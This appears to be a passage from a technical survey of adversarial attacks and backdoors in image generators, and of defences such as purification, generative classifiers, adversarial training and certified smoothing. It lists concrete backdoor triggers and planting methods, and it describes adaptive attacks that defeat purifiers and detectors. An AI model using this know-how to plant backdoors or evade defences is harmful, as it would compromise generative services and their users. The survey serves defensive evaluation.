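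How much a dormant backdoor matters is open to dispute. Rawat and colleagues argue that a company would have to withdraw a generator as soon as it learned that the model could produce offensive or illegal pictures, even if no one had ever triggered them. Many clean generators would also fail that standard, since a search can find out-domain examples in them. In both cases, the practical risk depends on whether an outsider can supply or predict the vector that produces the picture. But evidence of tampering is still a good reason to reject a model, since whoever tampered with it may have made other changes.

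### Backdoors in diffusion models

A tester today is more likely to receive a diffusion model than a GAN. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, compared nine attacks and four defences for such models. They write the attacker's training loss as

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}}$$

The last term keeps normal outputs close to those of the clean model, like the stealth term of Rawat and colleagues. The other two plant the backdoor, one through the prompt and one through the starting noise, because either input to a text-to-image model can carry a trigger.

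The planted output can be a fixed image, a patch on an otherwise normal image, an extra object, a replaced object or a different style. Lin and colleagues point out that defences designed for classifiers don't transfer directly to generators, partly because of this variety. Unlike a classifier, a generator has no limited list of labels that an attacker could be aiming for. If the trigger turns a dog into a cat, the picture looks fine on its own, and only comparing it with the prompt reveals the error.

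The triggers can be just as ordinary. In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested their defence against five attacks, four of which hide a backdoor in different places.

| Attack | How the attacker plants the backdoor | Trigger in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Fine-tuning on poisoned data | An invisible zero-width space, or "I like this photo." |
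| RickRolling | Changing how the model represents the text | A Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "o" |
| EvilEdit | Editing the weights that connect text to image | "beautiful cat" |
| MasqLoRA | Hiding it in a LoRA module, a small add-on to the model | "cool car" |

A service can defend against invisible characters and look-alike letters by removing or replacing them before the prompt reaches the model, but it can't do the same with an ordinary phrase like "beautiful cat". The last row also means that inspecting the main model isn't enough if users can load add-ons from elsewhere.

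### Checking the model or checking each prompt

Some defences try to detect a backdoor before anyone uses the model, for example by searching for an input change that acts as a trigger. According to *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025), finding a candidate trigger doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor, because the search also returns one for clean models. The paper therefore adds two checks. The first compares the model's outputs with and without the candidate, though a backdoor with several different targets could evade this check. The second uses an earlier finding that the search on a clean model ends close to zero, and sets its threshold from several clean models. The same kind of control made the search on the retrained CIFAR-10 generator informative. One drawback of the framework is that an attacker can use the recovered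 trigger to strengthen the backdoor.

Other defences examine each prompt while the model is running. The method of Li and colleagues learns what normal generation looks like. At every denoising step, it summarises the model's internal state in a short list of numbers $r_t$, drawn from the links between words and image regions, the partly finished image and the predicted noise. A small network $F_\theta$, trained only on harmless prompts, predicts the next summary from the current one. The method then measures how wrong the prediction was:

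$$E_t=\frac{1}{d}\,\big\|r_{t+1}-F_\theta(r_t,t)\big\|_2^2$$

where $d$ is the length of the summary. It averages this error over short windows of steps and flags the prompt if the highest average exceeds a threshold. To find the trigger, it replaces one word at a time with a nearly meaningless one and checks which replacement lowers the score most.

With this design, the defender needn't know how the attack works, but the theoretical guarantee is limited. Li and colleagues prove that if the network's normal prediction error is at most $\eta$ and the backdoor shifts a step by $\|\delta\|$, the error on a triggered prompt is at least $\|\delta\|-\eta$. This is certain to exceed the normal error only when the shift is larger than $2\eta$. An attacker could try to train the backdoor to keep the shift at each step below that limit, so a tester should include this adaptive attack.

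The threshold also determines the number of false alarms. Li and colleagues set it at the average score for harmless prompts plus a chosen number of standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold three standard deviations above the average would flag about 1,350 of every million harmless prompts. If only ten prompts in a million contain the trigger, more than 99% of the alarms would be false. The monitor can support an investigation, but blocking every flagged prompt would mostly affect innocent users. It also can't show in advance that a model is safe, because it detects nothing until someone uses the trigger.

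*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) reports that earlier prompt-level detectors become much less effective against stealthy attacks with implicit triggers. Its method probes the model by scaling the cross-attention, the part that connects words to image regions, instead of only observing normal generation.

*PEPPER* (2025) rewrites every prompt to disable any trigger it may contain, without first checking for one. The paper criticises two earlier defences because, after finding a backdoor, T2IShield damages the prompt's meaning, so the picture no longer fits it, and UFID discards the model entirely. Replacing words with synonyms didn't reliably stop the backdoors, but the backdoors became less effective in long, detailed prompts. Because every prompt is rewritten, false alarms can't occur. However, rewriting changes what users asked for and leaves triggers in the starting noise untouched,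 so the service should also generate that noise itself.

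## Judging whether a generative model is harder to fool than a classifier

There are two reasons to expect a generative model to be harder to fool than a classifier. First, a generative model has to account for every pixel, whereas a classifier can ignore much of the image because it only has to tell labels apart. The generative model should therefore give a low probability to an image that an attacker has altered. Second, its larger output seems to help, because an attacker has to control thousands of pixel values to produce a particular wrong picture but only has to change one label to fool a classifier.

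The argument from probability applies when a generative model labels images or cleans them before a classifier receives them, while the argument from output size applies to the images a generator produces. Most of the direct evidence concerns labelling.

### Choosing a label by Bayes' rule

Most classifiers are discriminative, which means that they compute $p(y|x)$, the probability of label $y$ for image $x$, directly. A generative classifier instead learns $p(x|y)$, the distribution of images that have each label. It combines this with $p(y)$, the frequency of the label:

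$$p(y|x)=\frac{p(x|y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x|y')\,p(y')}$$

The denominator, $p(x)$, is the same for every label, so the classifier picks the label with the largest $p(x|y)\,p(y)$. Since $p(x)$ is also the model's overall density for the image, a defender can reject images with an unusually low density without extra computation.

In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) built several generative classifiers from VAEs and tested them on MNIST and on a two-label version of CIFAR-10 with only airplanes and frogs. On all ten CIFAR-10 labels, two of their designs classified fewer than half of the unperturbed images correctly. The table gives the range of accuracy under attack for four designs. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's scores.

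| Data and budget (pixel values from 0 to 1) | White-box PGD | Black-box SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 2.3–29.7% | 55.9–79.0% |
| Airplanes and frogs, 0.05 | 67.3–83.9% | 95.2–96.4% |

The generative classifiers generally withstood white-box attacks better than the discriminative ones, and fooling them took larger perturbations. The airplane and frog results look strong for a perturbation budget of about 13/255. However, the attacker had only one wrong label to aim for, and the test used only images that every model had already labelled correctly. The discriminative models in the main comparison also had no adversarial training, so the experiment doesn't show that generative classifiers beat the best available defence.

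Gradient masking could explain any result in which a generative model seems harder to fool. Li and colleagues argue against it because black-box attacks fooled their models less often than PGD did. But PGD overstated the robustness of their best design. Adding momentum to the attack lowered the design's accuracy from 30.8% to 5.0% on MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.3, and from 65.6% to 37.6% on images of airplanes and frogs at 0.1.

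The density check worked better on digits than on photographs. It detected attacks on MNIST at budgets of 0.3 and above, where the changes were already obvious, but missed visible changes to airplanes and frogs at 0.1. The attacker in these tests didn't know about the check. When Li and colleagues attacked the classifier and the check together, the check detected fewer attacks, but fewer attacks changed the label. They don't claim robustness to all attacks, and they cite the successful attacks on VAEs by Kos, Tabacof and their colleagues as a reason for caution.

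### Why a density check can miss an attack

A small example shows why the check is weaker than it sounds. It is a new calculation and doesn't come from any of the papers. Suppose each input is a list of 100 numbers, all with variance 1. In class A the numbers have a mean of 0.2, in class B they have a mean of −0.2, and the two classes are equally common. The difference between the two log-densities is

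$$\log p(x|A)-\log p(x|B)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{100}\big[(x_i+0.2)^2-(x_i-0.2)^2\big]=0.4\sum_{i=1}^{100}x_i$$

The best generative classifier therefore picks A when the sum of the numbers is positive. The best discriminative classifier gives every number a weight of 0.4 and makes the same choice. Both are right 97.7% of the time. Because they share a boundary, which lies 0.2 per coordinate from each mean, any perturbation that fools one also fools the other.

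Now an attacker lowers every number in a class A input by 0.2. If $x_i=0.2+n_i$, where $n_i$ is the random part, the log-density under class A changes by

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{100}\big[n_i^2-(n_i-0.2)^2\big]=0.2\sum_{i=1}^{100}n_i-2$$

This lowers the log-density for class A by 2 on average and cuts accuracy on that class to 50%. But the log-density of ordinary class A inputs already varies with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100/2}\approx 7$, so a check that rejects 5% of unaltered inputs would reject only about 9% of the altered ones. A defender who doesn't know the true class has to use the overall log-density, $\log p(x)$, which falls by only about 0.3 on average because both classes contribute to $p(x)$ near the boundary.

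With a budget of 0.4, the attacker can turn a class A input into one that follows the class B distribution exactly. No density check could then distinguish it from a genuine class B input.

In this example the altered input fits class B better, so the classifiers aren't making a mistake. But an attacked photograph of a cat still looks like a cat to a person. A generative classifier can gain an advantage on such photographs only if its density matches what people see more closely than a discriminative classifier's boundary does, and using Bayes' rule doesn't ensure that by itself.

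### Attacking the classifier and the check together

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) reports the same imbalance in trained networks. A model gives the correct one of ten labels a probability of 99.999% if the image's log-density under that label exceeds that under each other label by only about 14 in natural logarithms (the paper gives the base-10 value, 6). An image's log-density is in the thousands and varies by far more than 14 between images, so the check doesn't flag an image with a wrong label as unusual.

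Training contributes to the problem because a model trained to maximise density gains little by using the label. Compared with treating all ten classes as equally likely, using the label can lower the loss by at most about $\log 10\approx 2.3$ per image, which is tiny next to the gain from modelling the pixels better. On CIFAR-10, a model trained this way labelled only 56.8% of images correctly. Putting more weight on the label raised this to between 83% and 84%, but made it a slightly worse density model.

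They also proved that a nearly perfect density model can still fail. In their construction, almost all of class 0 lies in a thin shell just outside a ball of radius 1, and most of class 1 lies much farther out. A few examples of each class lie inside the ball, most of them from class 0. The model spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the shell. In high dimensions, nearly all of that volume is in the shell, so the model is almost exactly right about class 0. But it gives class 0 far too little density inside the ball and labels everything there as class 1. An attacker can get the wrong label by pushing a class 0 example inward by no more than the thickness of the shell, which also raises the model's density for the input. This attack works on almost half of the data.

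The theorem shows that a good fit doesn't guarantee robustness, but it doesn't show that real data have this shape. Fetaya and colleagues tested robustness on real images by attacking flow models, which are generative models that can compute an exact density. They used one attack that follows gradients and another, the boundary attack, that uses only the model's decisions. The boundary attack starts from a real image of the wrong class and moves it towards the victim's image as long as it keeps the wrong label and passes the check.

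| Attack on classifier and density check | Successful and undetected on MNIST | Successful and undetected on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack (Carlini–Wagner) | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Boundary attack | 0% | 100% |

Testing with only the gradient attack would have made the CIFAR-10 model look safer than the MNIST one. The boundary attack reversed that result with very small perturbations. Their L2 size was at most 33/255, or about 0.13, whereas a per-pixel budget of 8/255 allows an L2 size of up to 1.74. Fetaya and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues didn't try the boundary attack.

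They explain the difference between the datasets by blending pairs of images from different classes. Between two digits, the density dropped sharply, and only 0.5% of pairs had a path on which every blend passed the check. Between two CIFAR-10 photographs, every blend passed, even with a threshold strict enough to reject 21% of real test photographs, and the blends had a slightly higher average density than real photographs. The boundary attack could therefore move between classes on CIFAR-10 without triggering the check.

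The researchers put CIFAR-10 photographs behind MNIST digits to find out whether the pictures or the labelling task caused this. The model still labelled 98% of the digits correctly, but the density between classes no longer dropped. Most of the information in such an image has nothing to do with the label, and the same is true of ordinary photographs. Good results on plain digits are therefore weak evidence for a system that handles photographs.

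### Diffusion models as classifiers

A better generative model might have a better density. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, turned a diffusion model into a classifier. They add noise $\epsilon$ to an image, have the model predict that noise for each possible label, and pick the label with the smallest prediction error. With equally common labels,

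$$p(y|x)\approx\frac{\exp\big(-\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big[w_t\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\|_2^2\big]\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(-\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big[w_t\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y')-\epsilon\|_2^2\big]\big)}$$

Here $x_t$ is the image with noise at level $t$, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction, and $w_t$ is the weight on that level. The prediction error replaces the log-density, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model.

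An ideal version of this classifier, one that fits the test images and their labels perfectly, had 100% accuracy under attack, but no defender can have such a model. Real versions did much worse. The table gives results for 512 CIFAR-10 images. The spatial attack warps an image slightly instead of changing each pixel value separately.

| Classifier | No attack | Per-pixel, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | Spatial |
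|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained against per-pixel attacks | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Three older generative classifiers | 92.90–95.90% | 0–8.20% | 0–26.37% | 0–0.05% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| Diffusion classifier with a cleaning step | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

The older generative classifiers show that choosing labels by density does not automatically protect a model. The plain diffusion classifier is far better than these, but against per-pixel attacks it is only about half as accurate as the adversarially trained network. It beats that network by a small margin under the L2 attack and by a huge one under the spatial attack. I would treat the spatial figure with caution, because the attack did not lower the diffusion classifier's accuracy at all and may have failed.

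Most of the per-pixel robustness comes from the cleaning step, which changes each pixel by at most 8/255 to lower the model's prediction error before the label is chosen. When Chen and colleagues put the same step in front of an ordinary convolutional classifier, its accuracy under attack was 71.68%. The 75.67% is therefore due more to cleaning the image than to using Bayes' rule.

It is also harder to verify. The cleaning step takes five rounds of optimisation, and computing exact gradients through all five needed too much memory, so Chen and colleagues used an approximation that treats the step as leaving the image unchanged. With one round, accuracy was 69.53% under the exact attack and 69.92% under the approximation. The small gap is reassuring, but errors could add up over five rounds. *TARO* (2026) argues that a white-box test of such a defence has to follow the gradient through the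 whole optimisation, including its second derivatives. By that standard, the 75.67% is an upper limit that still needs an exact test.

More recent papers support narrower claims. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) finds that generative classifiers cope better when test images differ from the training images in realistic ways. This robustness matters in practice, but it doesn't involve an attacker searching for the worst image. The paper also says that diffusion-based versions take an impractical amount of computation to run. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports that classifiers using a diffusion model's internal features have good robustness without adversarial training. These classifiers predict the label directly, so their results don't support the argument from probability.

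*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) instead uses diffusion models to improve adversarial training, partly by generating extra training images. This consistently raised robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and it adds no computation when the classifier runs. According to the paper, the competitive models on RobustBench still rely on adversarial training.

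### Defense-GAN

Purification keeps the ordinary classifier and uses the generative model to clean its input. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, did this with a GAN trained on unperturbed images. For each input $x$, the defence looks for the latent vector whose output is closest:

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$$

The defense takes a fixed number of gradient steps from several random starting points and passes the best $G(z^*)$ to the classifier instead of the attacker's image. The hope is that the generator can reproduce a digit but not the perturbation added to it.

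The experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. FGSM attacks computed on a substitute model lowered the accuracy of undefended classifiers by up to 70%, and Defense-GAN restored much of it for every combination of classifier and substitute. Samangouei and colleagues also reported success against white-box attacks. They listed the difficulty of computing gradients through the search as one of the method's advantages. This describes gradient masking, so testers have reason to doubt the white-box results.

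An adaptive attacker can get around the search in two ways. One is BPDA, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2018. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but replaces it with a simpler function when computing the gradient. This function usually returns its input unchanged, which works well if the defence makes only small changes.

The other way is to search among the generator's own outputs for an image that looks like the original but gets the wrong label. A perfect Defense-GAN would return such an image unchanged, because the generator can already produce it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that a search of this kind broke Defense-GAN. The defence rests on the mistaken assumption that the classifier will correctly label any image the generator can produce. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) also says that adversarial examples made by a generative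 model may defeat Defense-GAN because they don't depend on an added perturbation.

The defence would be even harder to build for photographs. A generator that can reproduce only a few kinds of image will distort many legitimate inputs, but a more flexible one may also reproduce the attacker's changes, as the CIFAR-10 generators of Pasquini and colleagues reproduced shoes and faces they had never been trained on.

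### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models made purification practical for photographs. DiffPure, the standard method, first mixes the input with random noise:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The defence adds noise to the input image, then runs the diffusion model's denoising steps to get a clean image for the classifier. The noise is meant to mask the perturbation while leaving the main shapes intact. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that more noise lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, while too little leaves the defence easy to attack.

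Estimates of DiffPure's robustness have fallen as the tests have improved. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024, revised 2026) is the most thorough of these re-evaluations. All the figures in the table are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but the test images and some other settings differ.

| Test of DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 71.29% |
| Chen and colleagues, exact gradients | 44.53% |
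| Kassis and colleagues, corrected gradients, one purification | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority vote of ten purifications | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, all ten purifications must give the right label | 17.19% |

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites another estimate, 45.83%, so several groups agree that the original figure was far too high.

Part of the fall comes from better gradients. Purification takes dozens of steps, and storing them all to calculate a gradient requires a lot of memory. Earlier attacks used approximations or contained programming errors, which Kassis and colleagues found and corrected. BPDA left 72.27% accuracy under the majority vote, while exact gradients left 39.45%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA is weaker. It treats the purifier as a function that changes nothing,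 which is nearly true of a blur or JPEG compression but gives the wrong gradient for a diffusion purifier, because diffusion changes even clean images considerably.

A broken gradient can make a defense look far more robust than it is, as happened with MimicDiffusion. This purifier generates the clean image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. MimicDiffusion reported 92.67% accuracy under attack, but its code ignored the gradient through the guide. With that gradient included, accuracy was 25.78% under a majority vote and 2.73% when all 128 purifications had to be classified correctly.

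The rest of the fall comes from how the test handles randomness. Each purification draws new noise, so the same image can get the right label once and a wrong one the next time. Suppose a perturbed image has a 5% chance of fooling the classifier on each attempt. The defence will usually pass a test with one attempt, but an attacker with ten independent attempts has a $1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$ chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker may be able to resubmit an image to a spam filter that many times, whereas a login system may block the account after a few failures. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* describes how to handle randomness as a matter of debate. A tester can avoid the debate by reporting how many attempts the real system allows.

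*Keep It Real* (2025) shows why many evaluations remain incomplete. A successful attack on a weak purifier with only nine diffusion steps took two days on two A100 GPUs and reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, notes that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences and that PGD with gradients averaged over the noise is more effective. It still uses AutoAttack with full gradients for comparability, so its own robustness figures may be too high.

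### What the purifier removes

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested whether purification still works when the attacker knows the noise in advance, as it should if it removes perturbations. The paper concluded that purifiers mainly use randomness to avoid the attack and cannot remove perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* similarly found that purification rarely restores the original image and mostly weakens perturbations by smoothing them.

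Researchers disagree about whether the diffusion model or the classifier is at fault when DiffPure fails. Chen and colleagues observed that attacks didn't make DiffPure output an image of another class. Some of the perturbation survived purification, and the ordinary classifier that received the image then failed. Kassis and colleagues argue that the attack manipulates the diffusion model itself, so that it produces images the classifier will misclassify. Their supporting theorem mainly establishes that following the full gradient optimises the whole purification process. It doesn't establish how successful an attack can be, so the measured accuracies are stronger evidence.

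If the classifier is the main weakness, putting a robust classifier behind the purifier should help, but this may not be enough if the attacker can control the purifier's output. Kassis and colleagues tested an adversarially trained classifier against a second attack, which makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, and accuracy fell to 0.78%. This is evidence against relying on the classifier alone, though adversarial training often fails against kinds of change it didn't include.

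The smooth attack also defeated the majority vote, leaving 0% to 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet across two purifiers and several classifiers. Random noise easily hides sharp changes to single pixels but has less effect on smooth changes. These accuracies aren't comparable with the 39.45% above, because the attack limits perceptual distance instead of the change to each pixel. Earlier work had found changes within that limit hard to notice.

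Simpler forms of cleaning follow the same pattern. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that look at web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. The test used 60 pages, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is large enough to matter.

### Comparing a label with a picture

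The argument from output size is partly right for targeted attacks, but a large output doesn't make a generator any harder to disrupt. For a small perturbation $\delta$, a network's output changes by roughly $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of its gradients. To produce a chosen picture, an attacker has to make $J\delta$ match thousands of values at once. Spoiling the picture takes only one direction that the network amplifies strongly, and extra output pixels can only add to the total damage.

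The number of pixels overstates the difficulty of an attack, even when the attacker wants the model to produce a particular image. In the MNIST autoencoder of Kos and colleagues, the decoder produces the whole image from 50 latent values, so the attacker only has to match those. The classifier they added was easier to fool than the decoder, but they had computed those perturbations to fool the classifier.

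Success rates can't show which kind of model is harder to fool either, because success is defined differently for each. The 99.6% rate for an undefended ResNet-50 is the share of wrong labels, while the 100% rate for three of the image translators is the share of outputs whose pixel error exceeded a chosen threshold. No pixel-error threshold is equivalent to a changed label.

A fairer comparison would attach both a decoder and a classifier to the same encoder, then attack each separately with the same perturbation budget and number of steps. People would label the reconstructed images, and the tester would count how often their labels match the attacker's target. The two attacks could then be compared by success rate, but only for goals that a label can express.

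Classification and generation therefore need separate robustness tests, even when one diffusion model does both. The 35.94% for the plain diffusion classifier is its accuracy on CIFAR-10 images under attacks that change each pixel by at most 8/255. It doesn't measure whether the same model would edit a perturbed photograph correctly. Similarly, Rudavskyy and Miri used image quality to measure the resistance of some GANs to poisoned training data, which doesn't show how those GANs respond to a manipulated latent vector. Readers can check a claim that one model is "more robust" than another only if it specifies the task, the attacker's budget and the measure of success.

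## Choosing defences for a generative system and testing them

None of the defences so far protects a generator at every point where it can be attacked, so its owner has to combine several. It makes sense to start with those that need the fewest resources and are the most dependable.

| Step, in order | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what outsiders control: latent vector, random seed, source of the weights | Forged vectors, predictable seeds, files altered after release | Perturbed photographs; backdoors the publisher planted |
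| Harden the network | Weak attacks, and part of the damage from strong ones | Strong attacks, larger budgets, kinds of change that training left out |
| Check the output | Pictures that are visibly broken or forbidden, whatever the cause | Pictures that look normal but are wrong; outputs optimised to pass the check |
| Attack the whole system with full knowledge of the other steps | Nothing by itself, but it finds weak points first | Attacks that the tester didn't think of |

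### Where generators fit in the NIST taxonomy

Many organisations will take their list of attacks from a public reference such as *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues divide AI systems into predictive ones, such as classifiers, and generative ones. For predictive systems they cover evasion (perturbing the input to a trained model), poisoning and privacy attacks, and for generative systems, poisoning, direct prompting (wording a request to get round a model's restrictions) and indirect prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the model reads).

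An image translator is generative, but the most direct attack on it is a perturbed photograph. This is a form of evasion, which the guide's index lists only under predictive systems. Someone who used only the generative list would miss this attack, so the owner of an image generator needs both lists. NIST has reported an error on the page where the index begins, so details may change, but the guide's introduction divides the attacks in the same way.

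Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out in their guide that nobody has such proofs for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. Developers adopt many defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. The guide cites one group that broke 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, and another that bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples.

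Three defences against evasion that have held up are adversarial training, randomised smoothing (adding noise to many copies of an input and combining the results) and formal verification (mathematically proving properties of the network). All three reduce accuracy in exchange for robustness and require more computation. Most of the evidence for them comes from classifiers rather than generators.

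### Limiting what outsiders control

Once the owner knows whether outsiders can choose the latent vector, the seed or neither, the next step is to limit that control where the product allows. For example, if users want to share or recreate a picture, the server can store the vector and give them an unrelated identifier.

The server should also keep a private record of the vectors and model version behind each output. Rawat and colleagues describe a company that trains other models on generated pictures and then learns that its generator had a backdoor. The company may have to scrap every product that depends on those pictures unless it can show that no planted picture got into the training data. If the generator is deterministic, the record would let the company recreate the pictures and inspect them.

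A digital signature shows that a model file is the one its publisher released, but a dishonest publisher could have planted a backdoor, so the owner still has to inspect the file for one. Public weights also give every attacker white-box access. Further private training changes the weights, but perturbations computed on the public version may still transfer to the retrained model.

These measures require few resources, and they don't depend on how robust the network is. But a face editor has to accept photographs from its users, so the network itself also needs to be somewhat robust.

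### Adversarial training for a GAN

Ruiz and colleagues, who attacked StarGAN and other image translators, also tried to defend them. Their first defence keeps the ordinary GAN objective but perturbs the photograph $x$ that enters the generator, where $c$ is the attribute to change:

$$\mathcal{L}_{G}=\mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x,c,\delta}[\log(1-D(G(x+\delta,c)))]$$

Training computes $\delta$ with ten steps of PGD, and the generator learns to turn the perturbed photograph into a picture that the discriminator classifies as real. This loss rewards realism, so a realistic picture of another person would also score well. StarGAN's other training terms, which the formula omits, have to keep the output faithful to the photograph. A penalty on the difference between $G(x+\delta,c)$ and $G(x,c)$ would address the problem more directly, but the paper doesn't test one.

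The second defence also trains the discriminator on perturbed images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{G+D}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\delta_1}[\log D(x+\delta_1)]+\mathbb{E}_{x,c,\delta_2,\delta_3}[\log(1-D(G(x+\delta_2,c)+\delta_3))]$$

$\delta_1$ changes the real photographs, $\delta_2$ changes the generator's input, and $\delta_3$ changes the generated picture before it reaches the discriminator. The paper doesn't explain why this helps. One plausible reason is that an ordinary discriminator is a fragile classifier, so a generator can fool it with faint patterns. A discriminator trained on perturbed images would have to rely on features that are harder to fake.

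In the experiment, StarGAN trained for 50,000 iterations with a budget of 0.1 and was tested at 0.05, which is probably about 6/255. The many-step attacks took ten steps. Some versions also blurred the photograph before editing it. The attacker knew about the blur and computed gradients through it. As in the paper's other tests, a disruption counted as successful if the mean squared error of the output reached 0.05.

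| Defence of StarGAN | Disrupted by FGSM | Disrupted by I-FGSM | Disrupted by PGD | Mean squared error with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.981 |
| Blur | 37.6% | 89.6% | 89.2% | 0.133 |
| Generator training | 15.6% | 96.0% | 95.2% | 0.186 |
| Joint training | 17.2% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 0.136 |
| Generator training and blur | 21.6% | 63.2% | 61.2% | 0.099 |
| Joint training and blur | 10.4% | 36.8% | 37.2% | 0.062 |

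A weak test makes these defences look stronger than they are. After joint training, FGSM disrupted 17.2% of outputs, so a defender who used only that attack would report that about five in six were safe. Under PGD, only about one in eight was. FGSM also ranks the defences wrongly. Under FGSM, generator training looks slightly better than joint training, and adding blur to generator training looks harmful. PGD shows the opposite in both cases.

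The success rate, on the other hand, understates the effect of joint training, which reduced the mean error under PGD to about a seventh but left most outputs above the 0.05 threshold. Even with blur added, the squared error was about 25 times the largest possible mean square of the perturbation, assuming inputs and outputs use the same scale. A typical pixel therefore changed at least five times as much in the output as in the input, compared with about twenty times without a defence.

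Even 37.2% is probably too optimistic. Ten steps is a short attack, and longer ones disrupted many more of GANimation's outputs. The test budget was also only half the training budget, so the table doesn't cover attacks larger than those the network trained on.

Ruiz and colleagues do not report the hardened networks' image quality on unperturbed photographs. This is a serious gap because a generator that returned the same grey square for every photograph would resist every disruption. Adversarial training usually makes classifiers less accurate, and blur removes detail that an editor may need. Before using either defence, an owner has to measure whether the service still makes the edits users ask for.

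### Why blur stops working

Blur removes fine patterns and keeps coarse ones. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much room this leaves an attacker. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the strength of a striped pattern that repeats every $P$ pixels by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2}$$

The blur in the table ($\sigma = 1.5$) almost erases stripes that repeat every 2 pixels, but it keeps half the strength of stripes that repeat every 8 pixels and 84% of the strength of those that repeat every 16. An attacker who ignores the blur will probably use much of the perturbation budget on fine patterns that the blur removes. If the attacker knows about the blur, they can compute the gradient through it, which steers the perturbation towards coarser patterns. This explains why PGD still disrupted 89.2% of the outputs of a StarGAN protected only by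 blur.

Keeping the type and strength of the blur secret provides only limited protection. Ruiz and colleagues designed a "spread-spectrum" attack that cycles through a list of blurs, using a different one at each step. The perturbation therefore has to work under many blurs, which may include the real one. They compared this attack with expectation over transformation, an earlier method that sums the loss over all the blurs at each step. Both defeated a variety of blurs. The spread-spectrum attack did better against strong Gaussian blur, and the earlier method did better on average against box blur. With $K$ blurs, the spread-spectrum attack needs only about $1/K$ of the computation.

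A tester who repeats the experiment should use $G(f_k(x))$ in the loss, because the text describes a blur applied before the generator. The printed formula, $f_k(G(x))$, blurs the generator's output instead. A secret blur is still useful against perturbations that people computed without considering it, but the owner should assume it will fail once attackers expect one.

### What a guarantee on a picture covers

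Any test can miss a stronger attack, so a mathematical guarantee would be better. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey, describes a guarantee that no perturbation below a stated size can move a model's output beyond a set tolerance. The defender can compute this guarantee for the deployed model. For a classifier, the natural tolerance is that the label stays the same, but for a generated image someone has to choose how to measure the change and how much of it to allow.

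Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, extended randomised smoothing to outputs such as images. For an input $x$ and a perturbation size $\epsilon_1$, their method finds a number $\epsilon_2$ such that, with high probability (99% in their experiments),

$$\|x-x'\|_2\le\epsilon_1\;\Rightarrow\; d\big(\bar f(x),\bar f(x')\big)\le\epsilon_2$$

for every $x'$. Here $\bar f$ is a smoothed version of the generator. The program adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the generator on each, and returns the output with the smallest median distance to the others. It then draws more noisy copies and measures the radius $R$ around that output that contains a large enough share of the results.

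A known property of Gaussian noise limits how many outputs a perturbation can push out of this ball. If the perturbation is as large as the noise's standard deviation, a ball that holds 87% of the outputs before the attack still holds at least 55% afterwards. The ball around the smoothed output for the attacked input contains about half of the outputs after the attack, so the two balls must overlap, which limits the distance between their centres. After allowing for error in approximating the centre, the certified distance is $3R$ for ordinary distances and $10R$ for the perceptual distance in the GAN experiment.

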